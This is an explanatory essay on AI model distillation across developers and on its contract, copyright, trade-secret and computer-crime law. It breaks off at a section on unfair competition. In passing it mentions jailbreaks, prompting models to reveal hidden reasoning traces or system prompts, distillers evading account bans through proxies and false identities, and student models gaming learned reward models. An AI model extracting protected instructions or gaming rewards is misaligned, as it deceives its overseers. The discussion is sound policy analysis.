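# Responsibility and provenance when AI models learn from other developers' models

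## How one developer's model comes to learn from another's

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on what another model, the teacher, produces, whether answers, written-out reasoning, probabilities or scores. Often one company owns both models. Harder questions arise when the teacher belongs to another developer, because the student may carry that developer's work, and some of its mistakes, into products the developer has never seen.

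A language model takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Developers train it in two phases. In pre-training, they run it on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public internet, and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This produces a base model, which continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Post-training then shapes how it responds. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce good answers token by token. In reinforcement learning, it writes answers, a rule or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

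Another model's output can enter at nearly every step. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a policy paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists synthetic training examples, reasoning traces, the cleaning of data and the scoring of answers. Two further routes belong beside them: direct matching of the teacher's probabilities, and the accidental intake of model-written web pages. A small problem makes the differences easier to see. How many whole numbers divide 360 exactly? (There are 24.)

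### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the technique its name. They wanted small, cheap models that behave like large ones, and they noticed that a large model's wrong answers are informative. A picture of a BMW has only a tiny chance of passing for a garbage truck, but a far smaller one of passing for a carrot. A bare label throws that away. Their student therefore learns from the teacher's whole spread of probabilities, which a "temperature" T first flattens:

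qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the teacher's raw score for option i. Suppose that at T = 1 a teacher answering the divisor question gives 24 a probability of 0.90, 20 a probability of 0.09 and 12 a probability of 0.01. At T = 2 the same scores give probabilities of about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07, so the wrong answers count for more in training.

On a standard test of handwritten digits, a small network made 146 errors when trained by itself and 74 when also trained to match the softened probabilities of a large network, which made 67. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the small network's training examples. After they adjusted a single bias term, it still recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test, though this figure is generous because they tuned the term on the test set. The small network had learned the shape of a 3 from the probabilities the large network assigned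 to other digits. Training data can evidently carry information that a reader would not see in it, and later experiments on hidden traits have taken this point much further.

A language model makes this kind of choice at every token. NVIDIA, a chipmaker that also publishes open models, describes a current training method in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). Its Lightning model trained on 1 trillion tokens of text while learning to match a larger NVIDIA model's predictions for the 128 most likely next tokens. The training objective gave a weight of 0.9 to matching those predictions and 0.1 to predicting the token that actually came next.

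In on-policy distillation, a newer variant, the student writes the text and the teacher only rates it. Each token receives the credit

A = log p(teacher) − log p(student)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gave it 0.2, A is about 1.1 and training makes the token more likely. If the two probabilities are equal, A is zero. The teacher generates no text. But both versions need the teacher's probabilities, so in practice the student's developer has to own the teacher or have a copy of its weights.

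### Training on answers and reasoning traces

Fine-tuning on answers requires only text. The student's developer sends the divisor question to the teacher, usually through an API, which lets one company's software send requests to a model on another company's servers. The teacher returns a few lines: 360 = 2³ × 3² × 5, so the count is 4 × 3 × 2 = 24. The developer stores the question and answer as a pair and may also record the teacher's name and the date. The stored answer is in the teacher's own wording, and the student learns to reproduce all of it, including the order of the steps and the tone.

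Stanford's *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) is an early example. The researchers started with 175 human-written examples and prompted OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to produce 52,000 more in the same style, for less than $500. Fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA 7B on them took three hours and cost less than $100 in computing. In a blind comparison, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89. The test was small, with five of the student authors as graders, and the researchers acknowledged its limits. Alpaca also gave shorter answers than ChatGPT, which they attributed to text-davinci-003's short outputs, so Alpaca had picked up a harmless habit along with the skill.

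Taori and colleagues barred commercial use, partly because OpenAI's terms prohibited developing competing models. They also published the 52,000 examples, which let anyone train on text from OpenAI's model without an OpenAI account.

A reasoning trace is the longer text a model writes while it works towards an answer. For the divisor question, it might contain a failed attempt to list the divisors by hand, the switch to prime factors and a check. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, showed that smaller models can gain a lot from such material. The company fine-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on about 800,000 samples from its own pipeline. The choice of teacher also matters. When NVIDIA used traces from DeepSeek V4 Pro, its student's reasoning largely stopped improving after one pass through them. A later student trained on traces from Moonshot AI's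 Kimi K3 kept improving over several passes. NVIDIA guesses that a smaller model takes longer to absorb Kimi's denser reasoning.

CNAS notes that many US developers hide their models' traces from users for this reason, although a well-made prompt can sometimes get a model to reveal them.

### Using the teacher as a judge

With a judge model the student does the writing. Its developer has it answer the divisor question 16 times, the number that both DeepSeek and NVIDIA have used, and sends each attempt to the judge, often with the correct answer attached. A verdict comes back, say 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Suppose four attempts reach 24 and twelve do not. DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimisation, turns each reward r into an advantage:

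A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the text of the four correct attempts and less likely to produce that of the twelve wrong ones. The developer has stored sixteen pieces of its own model's writing and a number for each, so a search of that file would find none of the teacher's phrasing.

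A sum this simple hardly needs a judge, since a rule can check for "24". DeepSeek used such rules for R1's mathematics and avoided learned reward models there because it had seen students find ways to score well without reasoning well. A capable judge is more useful when no rule can check the answer. CNAS gives the example of converting an entire codebase into another programming language while preserving every feature.

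To train for helpfulness, DeepSeek had its V3 model compare pairs of answers, four times per pair, and trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. Repeated choices between two acceptable answers convey much more about the judge's preferences than right-or-wrong verdicts on sums do, so there is more opportunity for unwanted traits to pass to the model being trained.

NVIDIA used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to judge mathematics and science answers while it trained an intermediate model for reasoning. At the published settings (80 updates, 256 questions each, 16 attempts per question, 95 per cent of them in mathematics or science), DeepSeek-V4-Flash would have judged about 311,000 answers. The intermediate model then served as one of several teachers for Nemotron 3.5 Super, so DeepSeek-V4-Flash's judgements influenced the released model indirectly.

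*Adversarial Distillation*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes a hybrid method in which the student model's developer asks the teacher model to explain the grades it gives. The developer keeps the explanations, so the training data includes the teacher's writing as well as its grades.

### Learning from the web by accident

A model can learn from other developers' models without anyone choosing them as teachers, because web pages used for training may contain text those models produced. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran AI detectors over 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to 2026 and corrected statistically for the detectors' errors. By August 2026, about 24 percent of crawlable pages held text that a model had written or edited, and since January 2025 the share had grown by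 8.1 percentage points a year. The share ranged from 11.6 percent on the web's most heavily linked sites to 27.5 percent on the least linked.

These are shares of pages, and they include pages that a person wrote and a model polished. Developers also filter what they collect, so the share in any given training set could be quite different. Still, such pages are hard to avoid. The pre-training data for Google DeepMind's open model Gemma 4 runs to January 2025, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). At the growth rate Visokay and colleagues give, roughly 11 per cent of crawlable pages by then held text that a model had written or polished. In post-training, Google DeepMind also filtered out "mistaken self-identification data". Pages on which another chatbot introduces itself would be one obvious source. A web page seldom names the model that wrote it, so a developer who trains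 on the page usually cannot record which model the text came from.

### How common distillation is, and when it is permitted

Distillation is now a routine part of post-training. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), a community article on the model-sharing site, surveys the year's technical reports and finds that many laboratories converged on training a separate expert for each skill, then merging the experts into one student by on-policy distillation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) both describe this method. Distillation is appealing partly because it takes less computing time. The Qwen team reported using about a tenth of the time reinforcement learning needs, with better results. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes the older arrangement, in which a smaller student learns from a large teacher. Hugging Face infers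 that Gemma 4 uses the same arrangement because its report describes similar post-training.

In nearly all of these cases the teacher is the company's own, often an earlier or more specialised copy of the student. They are good evidence that distillation is normal and weak evidence about learning from rivals. For that, the best public source is a developer that names its outside teachers, as NVIDIA does for Nemotron 3.5 Super:

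| Outside model | Developer | What it supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Reasoning traces in mathematics and science; demonstrations of image tools |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Mathematical proofs |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | Verdicts on mathematics and science answers; long translations |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | Solutions to competitive-programming problems |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google DeepMind | Translations into Indian languages, with quality scores; fixed answers for comparison in preference training |

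All five have open weights, so anyone can download and run them. The Frontier Model Forum counts distillation as authorised when it happens within one company or under a permissive licence, and Gemma 4's Apache 2.0 licence is permissive. A developer can also give permission directly, as OpenAI does by offering customers tools for distilling its models into custom versions.

Closed models, by contrast, are offered through APIs whose terms generally forbid customers to use the outputs to build competing models. Unauthorised distillation is distillation against the wishes of the teacher model's developer. US companies and agencies call it "adversarial" or "malicious". CNAS reserves the label for unauthorised access on behalf of foreign adversaries, while the Frontier Model Forum uses it regardless of nationality.

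After Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of "distillation attacks", Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI objected to the term in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*. He argues that the wrong lies in jailbreaking and false identities, and that the label will taint a standard technique. This seems right as a description of the engineering, since the training step is the same whether or not the teacher's developer consents. But his argument doesn't settle the case of a paying customer who deceives nobody yet breaks the terms by training a competing model on the teacher's answers. Lambert calls this a grey area and says companies have largely left the rule unenforced.

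### The parties

Five parties recur in disputes over such training. The teacher's developer made the model that supplied the material. An intermediary, such as a cloud company, a reseller or the publisher of a dataset, may have passed the material on. The student's developer trained the student on it. A deployer, such as a bank or a clinic, uses the student in a product, and the injured person is someone harmed when that product goes wrong.

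Each party in the chain usually deals only with those next to it. A customer who uses Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's cloud service sends requests to Amazon, which promises not to share inputs and outputs with the model's developer, so Anthropic may never see them. One organisation can also hold two positions, as Stanford did when it was both the student's developer and the dataset's publisher. NVIDIA has announced the release of about 2.83 trillion tokens of text in Indian languages, most of it translated by Google's Gemma 4. The stage of Super's training that drew on this corpus used only about 10 billion tokens of Indian-language text. Another company can now train a model on the text NVIDIA released, and so learn from Gemma, without dealing with Google.

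When more steps separate one model from another, it becomes less clear whether the second is "distilled" from the first. Lambert imagines a developer who uses a GPT model to create training examples for a small program that turns PDFs into clean text, runs the program on many documents, and trains a new model from scratch on the result. Lambert leaves open whether the new model is distilled from GPT.

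When a student model learns from another developer's teacher model, we need to know whether the training was allowed, whether anyone can show that it happened, and who is responsible if the student harms someone through a flaw it took from the teacher. The evidence of training may be a file of answers, a column of numbers, or nothing at all.

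## What terms of service and licences allow

Permission to learn from another developer's model usually depends on a contract, either the terms of service for a closed model or the licence for an open-weight one. In the United States, it is uncertain whether a court would enforce a customer's promise not to build a rival, and the promise binds only those who made it.

### What the companies forbid

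OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) for individuals, in force since 1 January, bar users from using output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI" and from extracting output automatically. OpenAI (2024) used the same wording, and a nearly identical ban goes back at least to March 2023.

Businesses and API customers accept a separate agreement. OpenAI's May 2025 version repeats the ban but allows two exceptions. Customers may use outputs to train a model that mainly sorts or classifies data, provided they do not distribute or sell the model. They may also customise OpenAI's own models through its fine-tuning service. OpenAI's *Business Terms* (2023) already contained both exceptions. Customers must also make sure their end users follow the rules, and may not buy, sell or transfer API keys.

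Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid business customers from accessing the service to build a competing product or train competing models, reselling it without approval, or helping anyone else try to do these things. These terms took effect on 17 June 2025, according to *Anthropic Commercial Terms* on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents. The ban on resale is fairly new; the March 2024 terms for customers who reached Claude through Google's cloud did not include it (Anthropic, 2024). Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which apply to individuals, contain a similar ban.

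Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is broader than either. It forbids training an AI model on Claude's outputs without prior authorisation, even if the model does not compete with Claude. The policy applies to everyone who submits an input, including people who use Claude through a cloud provider, an authorised reseller or another company's app. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. An earlier version gave only "model scraping" as an example of forbidden training, and Anthropic has since added "model distillation".

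The fullest comparison of other developers' terms is in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), by Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford. It quotes Google's May 2024 terms for the Gemini API, which barred customers from using the service to develop competing models. Microsoft's July 2024 terms went further and barred customers from using its AI services to create, train or improve any other AI service, "directly or indirectly".

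| Terms for closed models | Who accepts them | What they forbid | Who owns the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, individuals (January 2026) | The user | Using output to develop competing models | The user |
| OpenAI, businesses (May 2025) | The customer, who answers for its end users | The same, apart from the two exceptions | The customer |
| Anthropic, individuals (October 2025) | The user | Developing competing products, including by training AI models; resale | The user, if the user complies with the terms |
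| Anthropic, businesses (June 2025) | The customer | Using access to build competing products or train competing models; unapproved resale | The customer, with Anthropic's own rights passing only if the customer complies |
| Henderson and Lemley on Google's Gemini API (May 2024) | The API user | Using the service to develop competing models | Google makes no claim |

Licences for open-weight models have become looser. Meta's Llama 2 licence of July 2023 barred people from using the model or its outputs to improve any other large language model. A year later, Meta dropped that ban in the Llama 3.1 licence and instead required developers of derivative models to start the model's name with "Llama". DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence in January 2025 and expressly allowed others to distil it. Alibaba has released many of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0, as Google did with Gemma 4. Neither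 the MIT licence nor Apache 2.0 restricts what people do with a model's outputs.

### What counts as competing, and whether judging counts

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic defines "compete" in its contracts. Anthropic's help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* comes closest to a definition. It allows customers to use outputs to train tools for sentiment analysis, search, information extraction or summarisation, but not to train general-purpose chatbots or models for open-ended text generation.

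The page is hard to apply to borderline cases. A summariser, for example, writes text, and the obvious way to train one is to have it reproduce Claude's summaries. But Anthropic's list of prohibited uses includes "using Outputs as training targets", and the Usage Policy requires authorisation for any training. A developer who wanted certainty would have to ask Anthropic in writing.

None of these companies mentions judging or scoring by name, but OpenAI defines output as whatever the service returns in response to an input, which includes a single digit. A developer who submits sixteen attempts at the divisor problem and receives sixteen verdicts has therefore received sixteen outputs. Using those verdicts as rewards to train a rival chatbot very probably breaks the rule.

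OpenAI's exception for classifiers may leave a loophole. A company could train a reward model on an OpenAI model's judgements of answers, then use the reward model to train a chatbot. The first step arguably falls within the exception if the company keeps the reward model in-house, because a reward model sorts good answers from bad. The second step uses OpenAI's output only indirectly, and OpenAI's clause lacks Microsoft's words "directly or indirectly". OpenAI would presumably answer that the company's purpose was always to train the chatbot. Anthropic's commercial clause leaves less room for this approach because it depends on why the customer accessed the service.

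### Assent, and people who never agreed

To enforce its terms, a company must first show that the other side agreed to them. Henderson and Lemley report that most American courts treat a visitor as bound by a site's terms if the site gave reasonable notice, for example through a conspicuous link. An API customer has to open an account and accept the terms, so agreement is rarely in doubt. A customer who gives a false name is probably still bound, since someone accepted the terms, but the company will have more trouble identifying whom to sue.

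A contract claim is weaker when a service requires no account. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal court in California rejected Meta's contract claim against Bright Data for collecting public pages from Facebook and Instagram, because the company could reach those pages without logging in. In October 2024, OpenAI was offering a version of ChatGPT that required no login.

Privity, the rule that a contract generally binds only its parties, is a larger obstacle. If a ChatGPT user posts a thousand conversations online and another developer trains on them, that developer has made no promise to OpenAI. Henderson and Lemley point out that courts have sometimes enforced restrictions on a particular object or piece of software against its later owners, but OpenAI attaches no such restriction to the text its models return. OpenAI might have a claim against the user who posted the conversations,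 but even that is doubtful, because AI companies generally let customers share what they receive. Hartford's *Demystifying OpenAI's Terms of Use with Regards to Dataset Licenses*, which is a blog post and not legal authority, also concludes that users own the output and can publish it under an open licence, and that OpenAI's restrictions do not bind later recipients.

Many developers who train on public chat logs also have OpenAI accounts, but that may not give OpenAI much of a claim against them. Its business agreement defines a customer's output as the response to that customer's own inputs and excludes responses requested by other users. On a literal reading, a customer who trains on somebody else's published logs is not using "Output". Anthropic's Usage Policy refers to "outputs" without that limit, so Anthropic could at least argue that an account holder has promised not to train on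 any of Claude's text, wherever it came from.

Privity, the rule that a contract binds only the parties to it, becomes a problem sooner for open-weight licences because they let people pass the model on. Users regularly upload copies with the licence changed or missing. Open-source software licences deal with this through copyright, because anyone who ignores the conditions loses permission to copy the program. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this works for model weights, because an automated process produces them and copyright may not protect them.

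### Does copyright law displace the promise?

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* is best known for arguing that federal copyright law may preempt, or displace, contractual bans on training with a model's output. On this argument, AI companies probably hold no copyright in what their models write, since no human wrote it, so they must rely on contract, which is a matter of state law. But the federal Copyright Act displaces state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright, and most courts apply that rule even to material that copyright leaves unprotected. A ban on copying a model's answers into a training set closely resembles a copyright in those answers, so the companies would be using a contract to obtain a right that Congress chose not to give them.

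The outcome depends partly on where the case is heard. US federal appeals courts, called circuits, mostly cover separate regions and don't have to follow one another. Courts generally ask whether the state-law claim contains an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit found that the agreement itself was an extra element, because a contract restrains only the people who made it, while copyright restrains everyone. A 2017 survey by the legal scholar Guy Rub, which Henderson and Lemley cite, listed the Fifth, Seventh, Ninth, Eleventh and Federal Circuits as taking this view.

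The Second Circuit ruled the other way in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius hosts song lyrics that fans transcribe. It did not own the lyrics, so when Google displayed copied transcriptions in search results, Genius sued for breach of its terms of service. The court held that copyright law displaced the claim because Genius was trying to control reproduction and derivative use. Henderson and Lemley call this "almost exactly the same scenario" as distillation. They group the Sixth Circuit, and "perhaps" the Ninth, with the Second, despite Rub's earlier count.

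*X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024) added a second ground on which copyright law can override terms of service. Bright Data had collected public posts from X, formerly Twitter, and sold them. X's users owned the posts and had given X a non-exclusive licence. X sued for breach of contract and several torts. Judge William Alsup, of the federal district court in northern California, asked whether X's claims would obstruct what Congress meant copyright law to do, which is a broader question than whether they were equivalent to copyright. He found that they would, and wrote that X would "entrench its own private copyright system". He reasoned that X wanted to exclude others from material it had no right to exclude them from, that its terms would cancel the public's right of fair use, and that they would take facts and other unprotected material out of the public domain.

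Henderson and Lemley think each reason fits the ban on competing models. The companies give users the outputs and then restrict their use, the outputs are mostly unprotected, and the companies claim fair use when they train on other people's work. PC Gamer's *Anthropic says it has identified thousands of fraudulent accounts taking Claude* drew attention to the last point. Anthropic had successfully defended its training on copyrighted books as fair use, and later agreed to pay $1.5 billion over claims that it had pirated copies.

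### The companies' reply

The companies have a stronger position than the comparison with X suggests. X was trying to protect public posts written by other people, whereas a company selling API access produces the text on its own computers at the request of a paying customer. Judge Alsup also said that his ruling did not concern an arm's-length contract between two sophisticated parties. An agreement between Anthropic and a rival laboratory comes closer to that than X's terms do, even if it is a standard form.

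Privity also helps the companies here. A developer who finds Claude's answers in a public dataset remains free to use them, so Anthropic's contract creates nothing like a right against the whole world. The Seventh Circuit reasoned the same way about the contract in *ProCD*.

The wording of a restriction also affects how closely it resembles a copyright claim. OpenAI restricts what customers do with output, which invites comparison with Genius's claim over the lyrics on its site. Anthropic's commercial terms restrict the purpose for which a customer may use the service, and a promise about access is less like a copyright claim. *License to Distill*, an analysis by the investment firm Variant, likewise considers claims over the training itself relatively weak and expects the dispute to centre on how the student model's developer got access.

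Anthropic also gives a safety reason. It says on its help page that models trained on Claude's outputs lack Claude's safeguards and that it cannot see how people use them. Henderson and Lemley accept that courts may treat "responsible use" terms more favourably than restraints on competition. However, Anthropic lets customers train a sentiment classifier on Claude's outputs but not a chatbot, and it says the difference is whether the model competes with its own, so a judge could reasonably conclude that safety is the lesser motive.

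The companies seem to have a reasonable case against a business that signed up for an API to build a rival, but a weak one against an ordinary chatbot user who clicked through the terms and owns the resulting text.

The contracts largely determine which law applies and where disputes are heard. OpenAI and Anthropic both choose California law for most customers, which would usually put a court case within the Ninth Circuit, where the law is least clear. Judge Alsup's ruling came from there, but it does not bind other judges. Both companies also send most disputes to private arbitration, so a claim for damages might never produce a public precedent. European business customers contract under Irish law, where an American rule about federal and state law gives them no defence.

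### Proving a breach, and what follows

A company that overcomes these objections still has to prove that a particular customer received the outputs, that they went into training, and that the resulting model competes. The company's own records can support only the first claim, since training takes place on the other developer's machines. Anthropic's commercial clause also raises a question about purpose. If a customer collected Claude's answers for an ordinary product and thought of training on them a year later, it is not obvious that the customer "accessed" the service to build a competitor.

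Closing an account requires less proof than any other remedy. Anthropic may suspend a business customer that it "reasonably believes" is breaking the rules, without first persuading a judge. AI Hackers' *Anthropic TOS Changes 2025*, a secondary source, reports that in August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI, which had been using Claude for benchmarking and safety tests. But a customer who has been cut off can return under another name or go through a reseller.

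Damages are a limited remedy. Anthropic's commercial terms exclude lost profits and limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. If a laboratory paid Anthropic $200,000 in a year and trained a model that cost Anthropic $5 million in lost business, Anthropic could recover at most $200,000 for the breach, and only if it could identify a loss other than lost profits. The limit applies only as far as the law allows, so a court or arbitrator might deny it to a customer who had committed fraud.

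OpenAI drafted its business agreement more carefully on this point, so a customer who breaks the restrictions can owe lost profits. Liability is still capped at 12 months' fees unless the customer acted with gross negligence or wilful misconduct, but a planned campaign to distil a competitor's model could well qualify as wilful. In their consumer terms, both companies limit only their own liability. An individual subscriber who trains a rival model therefore has no contractual cap on what they owe, though they probably have too little money to be worth suing.

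An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, may be more useful to a company than damages. Both companies keep the right to seek one in court despite their arbitration clauses. A judge could order a developer to stop using the service and might order it to delete the stored answers. It is much less certain that a judge would also order the developer to withdraw a finished model, and neither company's terms provide for that.

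In 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued for money or an injunction under such terms. They suggest that one reason is that AI companies collect text from websites whose own terms often forbid it. If a company won a ruling in favour of its terms of service, those websites could use the ruling against it.

### The objection from competition law

Taken literally, these clauses let a company sell a general-purpose tool on condition that buyers do not use it to compete with the seller. Henderson and Lemley consider that objectionable in itself. US antitrust law generally lets a business refuse to deal with a competitor, but a business that agrees to deal and demands a promise not to compete in return faces more scrutiny. In *Crowder v. LinkedIn* (2024), a California court let a case proceed on the claim that LinkedIn gave better data access to companies that made such promises.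 Under a related doctrine in copyright law, an appeals court in *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990) refused to enforce the copyright in a program whose owner had made licensees promise not to develop competing software for 99 years. That doctrine is a defence to copyright claims, however, and would not directly defeat a contract claim.

The companies can reply that they leave customers free to compete by other means. This fairly describes OpenAI's clause, under which a customer may build a rival chatbot from its own data as long as it keeps OpenAI's outputs out of the project. It describes Anthropic's less well, because a ban on accessing Claude "to build a competing product or service" could cover a programmer at a rival firm who asks Claude to fix a bug. The companies can also argue that developers would have less reason to pay for the original training if competitors could cheaply copy what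 a model has learned.

A challenger would normally also have to show that the seller has market power and that the clause harms competition as a whole. The availability of open-weight models strongly supports the companies' position here. NVIDIA found five outside models for Nemotron 3.5 Super without needing a closed one. However, such restrictions are widespread. ConductAtlas' *No Use of Output to Compete with OpenAI* classes OpenAI's as a common provision, with a count of 282 out of 352 platforms. The objection would be much stronger if the best teacher models were all closed and all carried the same ban. While good open models remain available under permissive licences, an antitrust case against any single company looks difficult.

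### Three trainers

Imagine three Californian companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar. Each trains a general-purpose chatbot on the same 50,000 answers from Claude.

Alder has its own API account and paid Anthropic $30,000 over the past year. It accepted the commercial terms, and Anthropic itself gives a general-purpose chatbot as an example of a competing model, so the breach is about as clear as it could be. Alder could argue preemption. *X Corp.* supports that argument, but the fact that the deal was made at arm's length weakens it. Anthropic can close the account immediately and ask a court to stop further use, but under the contract it could normally recover no more than $30,000.

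Birch bought its access from a reseller. If Anthropic had authorised that reseller, Birch probably accepted the Usage Policy as a condition of the sale, and either the reseller or Anthropic could cut it off. Suing Birch would be harder, because its contract may be with the reseller alone. If the reseller was unauthorised and ran Birch's requests through consumer subscriptions, the reseller has plainly broken Anthropic's terms, but Birch may never have seen them. Any claim against Birch would probably have to rest on something other than contract, such as trade secret or computer-crime law. Anthropic could trace the requests to the reseller's accounts, but would need the reseller's records, or an admission, to learn that Birch existed.

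Cedar downloaded the answers from a public website, where Alder had posted them under an MIT licence. Cedar has no account or agreement with Anthropic, so Anthropic has no contractual means of making it delete the file or withdraw the chatbot. Anthropic could pursue Alder for supporting a third party's attempt to train a competing model, though its case would be stronger if it could show that Alder published the data for that purpose. The MIT licence may give Cedar no rights, because Anthropic passes its rights in outputs to customers only if they comply with its terms, and Alder did not. But if nobody holds a copyright in the answers, Cedar needs no licence to use them.

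## Copyright, trade secrets, computer crime and new government measures

Anthropic has no contract with Cedar, the imaginary company that downloaded Claude's answers from a public website. Any claim against Cedar would have to rest on law that applies without a contract, such as copyright, trade secrets, computer crime or unfair competition. None of these clearly makes distillation theft, though US politicians often speak as if one did. The most promising theory, computer crime, concerns how a developer gained access to the teacher model's service, which Cedar never accessed.

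### Copyright

A copyright claimant must own a valid copyright and show that the defendant copied protected expression. A claim over distillation usually fails on ownership, because US law requires a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register an image whose owner had named a machine as its sole author. When Claude answers the divisor question, nobody at Anthropic writes the answer. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, rules out copyright partly for this reason. He adds that distillation cannot copy the parts of a model that copyright might protect, such as its software code.

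There are marginal exceptions. A customer who heavily rewrites an answer may own a copyright in the result, but any claim then belongs to the customer, not the AI company. Staff at AI companies write system prompts, the hidden instructions that guide a model's replies, so a developer who tricks a model into printing one and trains on it might infringe, though few distillers would mind losing that text. A judge model's verdict of 1 or 0 contains no expression. If a teacher's answer reproduces a passage from a novel, the student's developer may inherit liability to the novelist, but the teacher's developer gains no claim.

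Sokhansanj would not want Congress to extend copyright to model outputs, because that would let AI companies control what everyone else does with text the companies did not write. He also dismisses patents, because learning from a model's answers does not in itself carry out a patented method, and the leading developers have not said that it does.

### Trade secrets

Information is a trade secret under federal law if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it. To win a claim, the owner must also show misappropriation, for instance that someone acquired the secret by theft, bribery or misrepresentation. Taking apart a lawfully bought product to see how it works is not misappropriation.

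A model's weights easily fit the definition of a trade secret, but distillation obtains only the model's outputs, not its weights. Toner (2026) made this point in April in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, explained that stealing a leading model requires copying a file of probably several terabytes. Her example of trade secret theft was Linwei Ding, who was convicted in January 2026 of taking confidential files, many of them about AI chips, while he worked at Google.

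Anyone with an account can get such answers, so it is hard to call them secret. The companies' best precedent is *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020). Compulife kept a database of life insurance premiums and let the public look up quotes online, one at a time. The defendants used a program to collect quotes in bulk. The Eleventh Circuit let the trade secret claim go ahead, because a large compilation can be secret even if the public can see each item in it. An AI company could similarly argue that millions of answers from Claude reveal what no ordinary customer could learn, even if a single answer reveals nothing.

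Sokhansanj regards *Compulife* as the outer limit of this argument and thinks mass distillation falls beyond it, because the case involved a proprietary database and alleged copying of software code. That seems right for ordinary answers. Compulife's quotes were already stored in a database, and the program rebuilt part of it. Claude generates its answers only when someone asks for them, and a student model that learns from them ends up with different weights from Claude's.

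Developers deliberately withhold their models' reasoning traces, unlike the answers they sell. Toner suggests that a company that uses distillation to recreate a competitor's training data might be acquiring trade secrets by improper means. Sokhansanj accepted in July that the case would be different if distillers could get full private reasoning, but he saw no evidence that they were doing so. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by October, Anthropic was alleging that large volumes of API requests were extracting Claude's reasoning traces. If Anthropic could prove that, it would have a much stronger trade secret claim over the traces than over Claude's answers.

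The courts have given little guidance. Sokhansanj mentions a recent lawsuit alleging that jailbreaking (using prompts to get round a model's restrictions) misappropriated trade secrets. Observers thought the claim highly questionable, and the parties settled before a judge ruled on it. No AI developer appears to have sued over distillation itself. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) also found no clear precedent on whether learning from a competitor's outputs infringes intellectual property.

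### Computer crime

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. Victims can also sue, usually if they lost at least $5,000.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant took money to look up a number plate in a police database. He broke his department's rules, but his login entitled him to search that database. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was allowed into that part of the system, whatever his reason for entering it. Alder, which trained a rival chatbot through its own API account, is in much the same position. It broke its contract with Anthropic but probably committed no computer crime.

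*United States v. Cuomo* is more useful to the companies. The defendants got past the login check on a state's public website by entering other people's details, then extracted protected records. The Second Circuit upheld their convictions. Sokhansanj sees this as a more promising way to deal with mass distillation, because AI companies often cut off customers they suspect, and some of those customers return through false accounts or proxies (computers that disguise where a request comes from).

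A distiller's resemblance to the *Cuomo* defendants will depend on which barriers it got around. A developer that uses a stolen API key has done nearly the same thing as they did. A developer that returns under an invented name after Anthropic has banned it at least knows that it has been shut out. Someone who uses a proxy to hide that they are in a blocked country has a somewhat better defence, particularly if Anthropic has never dealt with them before. A customer who gives a false company name on a form that nobody checks has done little more than break the terms. The records in *Cuomo* were also closed to the public, whereas a distiller receives answers that any paying customer could have had. A court might think this difference irrelevant, since the statute is about authorisation, but defendants would certainly raise it.

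This law has an advantage over copyright and trade secrets because the content of the reply hardly matters. Sixteen verdicts on the divisor problem count as information just as sixteen essays do. But a conviction would be for the entry and would not establish that any of the material went into training. Cedar would not be at risk of conviction, and Birch, which bought Claude access from a reseller, would be at risk only if it knew that the reseller was bypassing Anthropic's controls.

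### Unfair competition

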